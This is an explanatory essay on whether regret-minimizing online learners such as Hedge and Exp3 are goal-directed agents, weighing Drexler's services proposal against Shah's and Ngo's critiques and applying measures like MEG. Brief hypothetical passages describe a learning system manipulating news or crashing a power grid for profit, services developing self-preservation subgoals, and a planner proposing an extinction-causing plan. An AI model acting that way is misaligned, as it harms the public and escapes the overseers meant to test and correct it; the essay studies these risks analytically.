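# Whether a regret-minimizing learner is a goal-directed agent

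## The question: services, agents and learners that keep adapting

A regret-minimizing learner is an algorithm that faces the same choice round after round, sees the reward from each round, and shifts towards the options that have done well. Computer scientists and economists call the study of such algorithms online learning. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that "online" means the algorithm must decide before all of its inputs have arrived. Regret is the total reward of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the learner's own total. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The classification of these algorithms matters in AI safety because one well-known proposal for getting the benefits of advanced AI relies on a distinction between bounded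 services and goal-pursuing agents, and a no-regret learner has features of both.

Suppose a web shop uses a program to set the price of a model of headphones that a rival shop also sells. Once an hour, the program reads the rival's price, records what its own last price earned, and picks its next price from a list of twenty between $60 and $98. Nobody at the shop approves the change.

Retailers use programs similar to this one. The Brookings article *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* draws on hourly data from Amazon, Walmart, Target and other large online retailers. The most sophisticated of them could change a price within the hour, and the fastest also appeared to respond automatically when a rival changed its price. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documents the same two practices. Neither finding shows that any of these retailers runs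 a no-regret learner. Some pricing software follows a fixed rule, and some, like the headphone program, adjusts its rule with experience.

Suppose the program earned $9,400 over a month, and a constant price of $78 would have earned $10,000 against the same sequence of rival prices. If no other constant price would have done better, the program's regret for the month is $600. This comparison holds the rival's prices fixed, so it misleads when the rival would have responded differently to a different price, as *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) points out. Most people would call the program a tool, but it also keeps working without supervision, gets better at making money, and adjusts when a competitor gets in its way. We would call that pursuing a goal if a person did it.

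### Drexler's services

The proposal comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His model, comprehensive AI services, starts from tasks that a system performs for a client. He proposed it to replace the habit of picturing advanced AI as one artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. A typical service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time. In his standard example, machine translation, the system receives a sentence, returns a translation, and is finished. Vast knowledge of history or engineering might improve the translation without giving the system any task beyond translating that sentence.

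Developing a new service is itself a service, so the collection could in principle cover everything people hoped to get from an AGI. Agents then become optional, though a client can still order one. Drexler explicitly includes adaptive, task-oriented agents among the products, so calling the headphone program an agent does not by itself put it outside his scheme.

He wants to keep services separate from a more specific package of traits. In a table contrasting evolved organisms with engineered systems, he lists continuity of existence, self-modification and world-oriented agency as necessary for the organisms and optional for the machines. He argues that researchers studying advanced AI have often carried over the biological assumptions without noticing. They imagine a system that exists continuously, changes itself and pursues goals in the world, when developers could instead start one on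 demand, build and update it themselves, and have it perform a specific task. The headphone program partly fits the biological description. It runs continuously, and it modifies itself in the thin sense that its stored numbers change. Its task is specific, though the reward for the task depends on what customers and a competitor do.

The proposal relies heavily on separating learning from performance. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. We would still recognize the scientist's intelligence, so competence must be different from ongoing learning. In software the split is routine, because each released version can be a fixed object. Drexler argues that the split usually holds even in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding what it does. The training system runs copies of an agent in some environment,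 records the results and computes a better version of the agent. The training algorithm takes no actions in the environment. The finished agent does act, but it doesn't learn from acting and needs no reward to keep performing.

His example of this arrangement at scale is a fleet of self-driving cars. The cars gather experience, a central operation trains on all of it together, and engineers can test the upgrade before any car receives it. Testing improves safety here because the product is fixed, so customers get the same version the engineers examined. A system that changes itself in use may come to behave differently from the version that passed the test.

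An online learner has no such gap. The headphone program never finishes training, because each hour's price is both an action in the market and an experiment whose result changes the next price. Drexler concedes that learning and action "can of course be fused in a single system". Later, after distinguishing the levels of developer, training system and trained agent, he adds that "levels can be collapsed". The second remark follows an example he calls unpleasantly realistic, a learning system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the money that flows into certain accounts. Such a system might learn that it could raise the value of a short position by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He also mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot that kept learning while it talked to people and whose training objectives included making conversations longer. Drexler recommends against building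 systems that never stop learning where keeping learning separate from action works as well, which he thinks is most of the time.

The separation between learning and acting is also a matter of degree. A shop could retrain its pricing rule every night on the day's sales and install the new version at dawn, which formally keeps the two apart. This protects the shop if someone has a chance to inspect the new rule before it sets prices, a chance that an hourly learner removes by design. If the installation is automatic and nobody looks at the rule first, very little of the benefit remains, and Drexler himself grants that when new code automatically replaces old code, "self modification" may be a natural name for it.

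In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) thought that separating training from use did not address the actual worry, which concerns systems that learn or plan while in use. One of his examples was online learning. Another was an ordinary trained policy with access to external memory, which might do its own planning even after training had ended. If he is right about the second example, fixing a system's parameters is not enough to make it a fixed product, because its behavior can also depend on what it stores in external memory.

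### Why the learning does not stop

Switching the learning off once the program performs well is reasonable for translation, since sentences do not change in response to the translator. But a competitor can study a fixed strategy for as long as it likes and then choose the best reply. For example, someone who plays rock half the time in rock-paper-scissors, and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, will lose more often than they win against anyone who notices and plays paper.

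One exception is a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time, and so cannot lose on average to anybody. But that player also gains nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while a learner would soon be playing mostly paper. Only someone who knows the game can work out the safe mixture, and the headphone shop does not know its rival's costs or how many customers would switch over a two-dollar difference in price.

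Fixed rules can be useful in pricing, too. Brookings gives the example of a shop whose software always undercuts a rival by $3, in a market where the competitive price would be $15. The rival knows that the shop will respond instantly to any cut, so it stops cutting and charges perhaps $20, while the faster shop charges $17. Both shops do better than they would at the competitive price, and customers pay more. An adaptive opponent therefore gives an owner a reason to want continued learning when being predictable costs the owner money, which is often but not always the case.

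When money is at stake, an opponent may probe a learner on purpose. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a strategic player who tries to work out a learner's payoffs from its behaviour. The learner must then balance keeping its regret low against staying flexible enough that the other player cannot easily read it. Constant learning does not fully protect it. According to *Robust Learning with Private Information*, when one side is trying to discover the other's private information, the demand for low regret against every possible opponent forces the learner into revealing experiments.

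Companies still have commercial reasons to build systems that act and learn at once. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI confined to giving people information will be less capable and less valuable than AI that acts on its own and keeps learning how to learn. Drexler doubts that this holds for strategic decisions, where stakes are high and people have time to weigh advice. He agrees that the value of fast reactions in tactical decisions gives firms and armies a motive to hand over control, despite the risks. Hourly pricing is highly tactical, so his account predicts that programs like the headphone one will be autonomous.

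### Two arguments about the same program

The case for calling the program an agent already starts from its persistence. Unlike a translation job, pricing never ends, because there is always another hour. The program also has an objective. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) calls online learners agents and gives their primary objective as maximizing cumulative reward over time. The strongest evidence is how the program responds to resistance. If the rival undercuts a price that used to work, the program moves to another, and if the rival blocks that one, it moves again. The owner supplied a measure of success, and the program found these responses without anyone writing them in, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by pursuing a goal. A no-regret guarantee extends this to every opponent, including ones built to thwart the program, by ensuring that it does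 nearly as well as its best fixed policy. Few people could prove the same about themselves. The program only sells headphones, but that makes its goal narrow and doesn't show that it lacks one.

The opposing case is based on how the program works. It stores twenty numbers, one for each price, and follows a rule for adding the latest result and choosing a price accordingly. It has no model of the rival, the market or itself, and it cannot come up with a twenty-first price. It does not predict what the rival will do tomorrow, and in the classical theory it would have no reason to. The standard model of online learning is stateless, which means that an action affects the payoff in its own round and, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* states, has no effect on later ones, so there is nothing to plan. The mathematicians who proved the theorem use the language of goals, but the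 program does not use the theorem. Even *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?*, which refers to agents, treats a learning algorithm as an operator that turns a stream of payoffs into a stream of strategies. Like a thermostat, the program can run for years by repeating a very small task.

Both arguments describe the program correctly, so more facts about it will not settle the question until someone says which facts are relevant. Each argument also has a weakness. A system can accumulate a large total reward by considering only one round at a time, so "maximizes cumulative reward" does not imply long-term planning. The opposing argument relies on statelessness, which is an assumption of the model. Today's headphone price may well change what the rival charges tomorrow, even if the designer left that effect out of the model. The argument from persistence under obstruction seems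 to me the hardest to dismiss, but it also applies, in a weaker form, to the thermostat.

### What makes something a service

On Shah's reading of the proposal, it matters less whether a system is called an agent. He counts systems trained by reinforcement learning on separate episodes as services. A single service may even be rational in the economist's sense, choosing whatever maximizes a utility function, provided that the function is bounded. But it has no long-term goal. Because it optimizes only a bounded task, it has no use for long-term planning, and so it should not develop convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims such as self-preservation that serve many different long-term goals. Such subgoals could still appear, he adds, if they help with the task before the bound is reached.

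On this reading the headphone program looks like a service, though "bounded time" is ambiguous. It could mean how long a system runs, or it could mean the system's horizon, which is how far into the future consequences count toward its objective. The program may run for ten years with a horizon of one hour. Shah's argument depends on the horizon being short. The length of the run matters only if something builds up as the program runs.

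A service in this sense can still be dangerous. In the discussion under Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why being bounded would stop a planning service told to cure cancer from proposing a plan that caused human extinction. Shah accepted that a plan maker counts as a service. The harmful subgoals would then be in the plan rather than the planner, which he expected to be easier to deal with, though he admitted he could not really say why.

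Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, summarized the proposal in similar terms: services are specialized and myopic, concerned with the current episode and not with the whole future. He questioned whether that would last. He found the notion of a "service" fuzzy, and thought it made sense for present technology but may not for something much more powerful. He also argued that some jobs need a long horizon. An overseer that assigns work to other services would have to carry out and monitor complicated plans, and might need arbitrarily long episodes. Competition for efficiency would push people out of the loop, and the consolidated system that remained might receive an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. Ngo also thought that learning new tasks rapidly, without retraining for each one, did not fit the services picture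 well.

He expected Drexler to answer that an overseer could itself consist of bounded services. The dispute would then be about whether such an assembly can compete with a unified system, an empirical question that neither man could settle in 2019. Shah's criterion is the easier of the two to apply to a particular learner, because one can check the learner's horizon. Ngo's doubts apply mainly to what a company might build around the headphone program, such as a manager program that decides which products to reprice and keeps whichever pricing learner brought in the most money over a year.

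### The order of the checks

Mostly practitioners have to make this judgement. An engineer at the shop must decide how much supervision the program needs. A competition authority may want to know whether pricing software follows the market or steers it, and Brookings notes that outsiders currently see little of how such software works. A company that deploys a language model faces a similar problem when the model changes its behaviour during a conversation with no update to its parameters.

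A sensible assessment of any of these systems starts by describing what the learner stores, what it observes, what it can do, and which alternatives define its regret. A test of goal-directedness is worth choosing only after that, since the available tests give conflicting results and some would classify a thermostat as goal-directed. The next thing to examine is the learner's state, because a system that carries nothing from one round to the next cannot keep a plan. Then come the learner's horizon and whether its objective includes the opponent's reactions. A short horizon is less conclusive than it seems if an outer loop selects or retrains learners on their long-run results, so that has to be checked before any verdict. The reach of the learner's actions also matters, since a learner with an open internet connection raises different concerns from one that chooses among twenty headphone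 prices, even if both use the same update rule. The final step is to establish what somebody can prove or audit. That may be a great deal for a learner with twenty numbers and a published rule, but the evidence about a language model has to come mainly from experiments, because nobody wrote down its rule for learning within a conversation.

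## Write down the learner: what it stores, sees, does and is compared with

A learner plays a game against an opponent for T rounds. In each round, the learner has the same n actions available, such as three moves in a game or twenty prices for headphones. The learner assigns a probability to every action, and the opponent assigns every action a reward between −1 and 1. The learner then draws one action at random using these probabilities and collects that action's reward. The rewards can come from any source, so the opponent may be a rival shop, a crowd of customers or the weather.

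It does require the opponent to commit before the draw. In Roth's draft textbook *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, the adversary may know the learner's probabilities but not the action drawn. Farina (2023) notes in *Learning in games* that nobody could guarantee low regret otherwise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who saw each draw could win all T rounds and leave the learner with −T. In every round, one of the three moves would have earned 1, another −1 and the third 0, so their totals over the T rounds sum to zero and at least one total is zero or more. The learner's regret would therefore be at least T.

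Write r(i, t) for the reward of action i in round t, and a(t) for the action that the learner played. Then:

Regret = maxᵢ Σ r(i, t) − Σ r(a(t), t)

Both sums run over rounds 1 to T. Because the learner draws its actions at random, theorists usually bound the expected regret, which replaces the second sum with its average over the possible draws. Many papers use losses instead of rewards and reverse the subtraction, which leaves the meaning unchanged.

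### Hedge, step by step

The standard example of a no-regret learner is Hedge, a form of the multiplicative weights method. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, credit it to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. It works like this:

1. Keep a running total for each action, starting at zero.
2. Give each action the weight exp(η × total), where η is a fixed positive number called the learning rate.
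3. Play each action with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. Look up what every action would have earned this round, add those rewards to the totals, and go back to step 2.

With η = 0.1, an action that leads another by ten points is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that leads by twenty is about 7.4 times as likely.

Roth shows that follow the leader, the rule of playing whichever action has the highest total, can do very badly. Suppose the losses of two actions alternate, so that whichever has just moved ahead incurs the loss in the next round. Follow the leader then incurs a loss in nearly every round, for a total of about T, while playing either action constantly would have lost about T/2. Hedge avoids this because its probabilities change only slightly when the totals change slightly.

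### Why the regret stays small

The proof tracks the sum of the weights and bounds it from above and below. Let S(i, t) be the total of action i after round t, and let W(t) = Σᵢ exp(η S(i, t)). Before play starts, every total is zero, so W(0) = n.

In round t each weight grows by a factor of exp(η r(i, t)). Since the learner's probabilities p(i, t) are the old weights divided by their sum:

W(t) / W(t−1) = Σᵢ p(i, t) exp(η r(i, t))

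The right-hand side is the average of exp(η × reward) over the learner's random choice. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality from 1963, limits such averages. If a random quantity X always lies in an interval of length L, then the average of exp(ηX) is at most exp(η × average of X + η²L²/8). *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses the lemma at the same point in its analysis of a related algorithm. Rewards between −1 and 1 have L = 2, so the last term becomes η²/2. Let G be the learner's total expected reward. Multiplying the inequality over all T rounds gives:

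W(T) ≤ n × exp(ηG + η²T/2)

For the other side, let S* be the final total of the best fixed action. Its weight is one of the terms in W(T), and all the terms are positive, so W(T) ≥ exp(ηS*). Putting the two together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives:

S* − G ≤ ln n/η + ηT/2

The left-hand side is the expected regret. A larger η shrinks the first term, because the learner settles on a good action sooner, but raises the second, because it also reacts more strongly to results that will not last. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln n/T), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(2T ln n). Doubling the number of rounds multiplies this bound by only about 1.4, so the average regret per round approaches zero or below, which makes Hedge a no-regret learner.

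The argument holds however the opponent picks the rewards, so the guarantee covers opponents who are trying to do harm. The constants vary between papers. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) uses a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's, which doubles the second term. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, quote a bound with ηT/8 for losses between 0 and 1, and rescaling the losses to run from −1 to 1 gives the bound above. They also give a learning rate that falls over the rounds for when T isn't known in advance, which makes the bound about 1.4 times as large.

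### Two hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors

A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and Hedge plays with η = 0.1. The opponent plays rock for 100 rounds and then scissors for 100. Hedge stores only the three totals in the table. The last two columns give its expected results.

| After round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Chance of paper next | Hedge's reward so far | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
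| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 87% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 99.995% | 88.5 | 11.5 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | −100 | 50% | 44.9 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0.005% | 87.5 | 12.5 |

By round 100, Hedge is almost certain to play paper, and the chance of rock is about one in 22,000. The opponent then switches to scissors. Each round now adds a point to rock's total and takes one from paper's, so the 100-point gap shrinks by two points a round and rock needs 50 rounds to draw level. Hedge loses most of those rounds, and its total reward falls from 88.5 to 44.9.

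Its regret also falls, from 11.5 to 5.1, because always playing paper, which had been the best fixed action, loses at least as heavily as the learner does. Someone monitoring only regret would see it improve during the learner's worst stretch.

Hedge moves to rock in the last 50 rounds and wins back nearly everything it lost. It finishes with 87.5, while always playing rock would have earned 100, so its regret is 12.5. The bound for these settings is ln 3/0.1 + 0.1 × 200/2, or about 21. The first term is about 11, which is nearly all of the actual regret. The second term adds 10 to the bound, but only 1.5 of the regret falls under it, because that part comes from randomness in the learner's choices and Hedge was close to certain in most rounds. In a single run, the random draws would move the regret up or down, with a standard deviation of about 5.5.

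Hedge reverses slowly because the totals it stores never fade. A thousand rounds of rock would have taken five hundred rounds of scissors to undo. This arithmetic fully explains the delay, even if the delay may look like stubbornness or loyalty to a plan.

### When the learner sees only its own reward

Step 4 of Hedge needs the reward of every action, including those the learner did not play. This is called full information. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives stock market investment as the classical case, since an investor can look up the next day how every stock did. Its example of bandit feedback is medical treatment, where a doctor learns how the patient responded to the treatment given, but not how the patient would have responded to the alternatives. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler who pulls one arm does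 not find out what the others would have paid.

The headphone program is much closer to the doctor. It gets data on what it earned at $78 last hour, but not on what it would have earned at $70. Pricing sometimes reveals a little more than the pure bandit model allows, since a customer who paid $78 would presumably have paid $70 too.

Auer and colleagues adapted Hedge to this situation and called the result Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Exp3 replaces the missing rewards with estimates. After each round, it divides the reward it received by the probability with which it had chosen that action, and uses the result as the action's estimated reward for the round. Every other action gets an estimate of zero. Suppose the program had a 5% chance of choosing $78, chose it, and earned 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its estimate for $78 is 0.4/0.05 = 8.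 That is far too high for one hour, but the estimate would have been zero in the other 95% of cases, so the average weighted by probability is exactly 0.4. This method, called importance weighting, gives Exp3 a running estimate for every action. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2015) notes that the estimate covers even the rounds in which Exp3 chose a different action.

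The estimates are right on average but very noisy, and an action that Exp3 stops trying yields no new information. A good price might do badly in its first few hours and never be tried again. The original Exp3 therefore explores by reserving a share γ of its probability and spreading it evenly over all the actions. With γ = 0.1 and twenty prices, every price keeps at least a 0.5% chance each hour, and about 72 hours in a 30-day month go to prices picked at random, regardless of past results. These random picks make the program charge $98 now and then, which someone reading the log might mistake for a test of the rival.

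Not every version of Exp3 has an exploration setting. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) builds Exp3 from importance weighting and exponential weights alone, so a program without an exploration setting may still have a guarantee.

A learner that gets less information has a larger regret bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and K actions, Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of Exp3 is at most 2.63√(gK ln K), where g is any upper bound on the best action's total reward. For the 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, after rescaling, this is about 135, compared with 21 for Hedge. Later versions of Exp3 have smaller bounds, but no algorithm with the same limited information can match Hedge's bound when there are many actions. Auer and colleagues showed that for any such algorithm, some reward distributions force regret on the order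 of √(KT) over T rounds, while Hedge's bound grows only with √(T ln K).

The difference can be very large. Suppose an hour's profit on the headphones always lies between $0 and $40. If the program could see what all twenty prices would have earned, Hedge's bound on average regret would fall below a dollar an hour after about 100 days. *Explore no more* (2015) gives a total regret bound of √(2TK ln K) for a well-tuned Exp3, and with that bound the average takes about 22 years to fall as low. These are worst-case figures, and a program in an ordinary market will probably learn much faster. But a shop that buys a "no-regret" pricing tool because of the theorem gets very little protection from the theorem in its first year.

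### One guarantee, many mechanisms

"Regret-minimizing" describes a learner's results. Farina defines a regret minimizer as a box with two operations, one that outputs the next strategy and one that takes in feedback on it. Any box qualifies if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever is inside. Hedge, for example, adds up rewards and never calculates regret.

The guarantee is also older than Hedge. By 1957, James Hannan and David Blackwell had constructed strategies that meet it, and game theorists still call such strategies Hannan-consistent. One of the simplest is a form of regret matching described in *Simple Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2012). It does calculate regret, which is how much better each fixed action would have done so far. It then plays each action with probability proportional to that amount, ignoring any that would have done worse.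 Follow the perturbed leader, described in Roth's draft, adds random noise to each action's total and plays the action with the best result.

Sergiu Hart calls rules of this kind adaptive heuristics. *Adaptive Heuristics* (Hart, 2005) describes them as "simple rules of behavior" that generate rational behaviour in the long run. Hart and Mas-Colell place them between learning dynamics and evolutionary dynamics. In learning dynamics, as they use the term, players hold and update beliefs about their opponents. In evolutionary dynamics, selection and mutation change the population, so nobody needs to think. Adaptive heuristics move a player in directions that seem to improve the payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell write that players who use regret matching "neither develop beliefs nor reply optimally".

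That description fits the headphone program very well, but it would be wrong for some other no-regret learners. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) concerns a family of methods that have something like beliefs. A Thompson sampler keeps a probability distribution over what the payoffs might be, draws one possibility from it, and acts as if that possibility were true. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* uses regret minimizers inside a program that searches through future moves of a game. The rule at each point of the search is as simple as Hedge, but the program around it looks ahead. A vendor could truthfully describe all of these as no-regret methods, and a buyer could not tell from the label which of them contains a model of the world or a planner.

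Small changes to a mechanism can also destroy the guarantee. If η is extremely large, Hedge turns into follow the leader and fails in the way Roth describes. *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) compares Hedge with softmax policy gradient, a common reinforcement learning method that also uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. The two were tested in a coin-matching game against an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Hedge adapted to the switch, but policy gradient didn't, because it scales each action's adjustment by the action's current probability, so an action that has become very unlikely recovers very slowly. Hedge doesn't scale its adjustments this way. At round 101 of the rock-paper-scissors game, it adds a full point to rock's score even though its chance of playing rock is one in 22,000.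 An assessor therefore needs to know the update rule and its settings as well as the name of the guarantee.

### "Maximizes cumulative reward"

The common description of a no-regret learner as maximizing its total reward goes beyond the guarantee, which compares the learner only with fixed actions. Here is how several players would do in the same 200 rounds, in expectation:

| Player | Total reward | Regret |
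|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0 | 100 |
| Hedge, η = 0.1 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Regret matching | 98 | 2 |
| Always rock, the best fixed action | 100 | 0 |
| Whatever beats the opponent's last move | 197 | −97 |
| Paper for 100 rounds, then rock | 200 | −100 |

Hedge's regret was well below its guaranteed bound, but it earned less than half of the 200 that a reward-maximizing player would have earned.

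It is also a mistake to infer a guarantee from a good record, as the second-last player shows. Playing whatever beats the opponent's last move works very well against an opponent who rarely changes moves. But an opponent who understood the rule could play rock, scissors, paper in rotation and win every round after the first. Each fixed move would about break even against that rotation, so the player's regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. One sequence also doesn't show that regret matching is generally better than Hedge.

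No algorithm can guarantee to do nearly as well as the last player in the table because, as Auer and colleagues point out, low regret against every possible sequence of actions is unattainable. They call regret against the best single action "weak regret". They also give a bound on regret against a sequence of actions, which grows with the number of times the sequence changes action. Over a long enough game, this bound guarantees that the learner does nearly as well per round as a player who switches once from paper to rock, but it gives no such guarantee against a player who switches every round.

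Whoever defines regret therefore chooses the comparator. In a 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi counts this freedom among the differences between online learning and ordinary statistical learning. Swap regret measures whether the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, and policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to different play. A claim of "low regret" is incomplete without the comparator.

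### A form to fill in

The description of a learner fits on half a page. The right-hand column assumes that the headphone program runs Exp3.

| Entry | Hedge at rock-paper-scissors | The headphone program |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule and settings | Exponential weights, η = 0.1 | Exp3, γ = 0.1 |
| State | Three totals | Twenty weights |
| Feedback | What every move would have earned | The profit at its own price |
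| Actions | Rock, paper, scissors | Twenty prices from $60 to $98 |
| Comparator | Best constant move | Best constant price, with the rival's prices held as they were |
| Who sets the reward | The rules of the game and the opponent's move | The owner chose profit as the measure; customers and the rival determine the amount |
| What ends the run | Round 200 | Nothing, until someone switches it off |

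The entry for state should include anything that can affect a later action. The headphone program also reads the rival's price every hour. If it saves those prices in a log that the update rule never reads, the state is still twenty weights. The table should include the log, and whatever the program computes from it, if a later version uses the log to choose a price.

The list of actions should include everything the software has permission to do, not only what it usually does. A program that normally picks one of twenty prices but also has a login for the shop's advertising account has more than twenty actions.

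The reward entry lists the measure and the amounts separately because different people control them. The owner can change the measure from profit to revenue, which would leave every total in the program in the old measure. The rival can change the amounts but not the measure.

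## Choose a test of goal-directedness and apply it

Researchers use different tests of goal-directedness, so two people can agree on every detail of how a learner is described and still disagree about whether it pursues a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a scale for "purpose". A system is at level 0 if it has no representation of a goal and only reacts, and at level 2 if it maintains a goal within a single context. Hedge fits neither description. It represents no goal, but it does more than react, because its totals reflect everything that has happened since round 1.

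The example is again Hedge with η = 0.1 in rock-paper-scissors, after 100 rounds against an opponent who always played rock. Its totals are 0 for rock, 100 for paper and −100 for scissors, so it plays paper next with probability 99.995%.

### Is "it wants to win" a useful description?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict a system from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, so the physical stance is more useful for predicting the stone.

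Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Their observer starts with even odds, then uses Bayes' rule to update them according to how well each kind of description predicts the behaviour. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard enough that a simple rule would rarely have got there.

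Hedge is a borderline case. The device description is short ("add up the rewards and favour the highest total"). The agent description is also short if the observer attributes to Hedge both the goal of winning and the belief that the opponent's next move will come from the same mix as all the earlier ones. If the opponent plays rock for 100 rounds and then scissors for 50, paper and rock both earn an average of a third of a point per round against that mix, and Hedge does play them equally often at round 150. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat borderline too, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

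The verdict also depends on what the observer knows. The shop that owns the headphone program can read its code and predict its behavior from the design. The rival has only a list of prices, so "it is trying to make money" may be the best description it has. Rohin Shah warns in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that people tend to default to "pursuing a goal" when they don't understand how something works. If the rival later obtained the code, the same program would seem less like an agent to it.

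### A number instead of a verdict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that a system pursues a certain payoff, compared with guessing at random. For one choice among n actions, the calculation works like this:

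1. Choose a payoff U(a) for each action a that the system might be pursuing.
2. Imagine a family of players who pursue this payoff with different degrees of competence β. Each plays action a with probability π_β(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(b)). A player with β = 0 acts at random, one with a large β nearly always picks the best action, and one with a very negative β nearly always picks the worst.
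3. Find the player who best predicts the real system's probabilities π(a), and subtract the score of a random guess:

MEG = max_β Σ_a π(a) [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

The name comes from the second step, where each player is as random as possible for the average payoff it earns. MEG runs from 0 to ln n. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse scores 0.19 if it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 (ln 2) if it always does.

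The imaginary players use the same exponential formula as Hedge. After 100 rounds against rock, each of Hedge's totals is 100 times that action's payoff against rock, so with η = 0.1 Hedge's probabilities match those of the player with β = 10. That player's probabilities are therefore the best possible prediction of Hedge's play, and MEG equals ln 3 minus the small amount of randomness left in that play. In the table below, the opponent switches to scissors after round 100, and the second column gives the opposing move used to define the payoff.

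| After round | Payoff against | Hedge's next move | MEG (maximum 1.099) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | All three equally likely | 0 |
| 20 | Rock | Paper, 87% | 0.66 |
| 100 | Rock | Paper, 99.995% | 1.098 |
| 100 | Scissors | Paper, 99.995% | 1.098 |
| 150 | Scissors | Rock or paper, 50% each | 0 |
| 200 | Scissors | Rock, 99.995% | 1.098 |

In the fourth row, Hedge scores nearly the maximum for the goal of beating scissors, even though it is about to lose almost every round. MEG also gives high scores to reliable losers, because such consistent losing is unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign. At round 150, the score is 0 because Hedge earns the same on average as a random player, so assuming that it wants to win does not help predict its moves.

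The algorithm is the same in every row. MEG scores the probabilities that Hedge has at one moment, so it would give the same score to a copy that could no longer learn. Raw scores are also hard to compare between systems. If the headphone program has settled on one price but still explores at random in a tenth of its hours, its MEG for a payoff that rewards only that price is about 2.4 out of a possible 3.0. That is more than twice Hedge's score, because the program chooses among twenty prices and Hedge among only three moves.

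An easy task can lower the score too. In a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal but 18.9 when four did. More policies do well at the easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal.

Under MEG, a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. In the classical model of online learning, an action has no effect on later rounds, so Hedge scores zero for pursuing later rewards. The headphone program's score is not guaranteed to be zero if its price today can change the rival's price tomorrow.

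### Change what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would settle on different behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

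Hedge passes easily. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it settles on paper. If the experimenter restarts the game with the rules reversed, so that scissors beats rock, it settles on scissors. A copy with its probabilities frozen after round 100 would keep playing paper under either set of rules, so it is not an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat the same way. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

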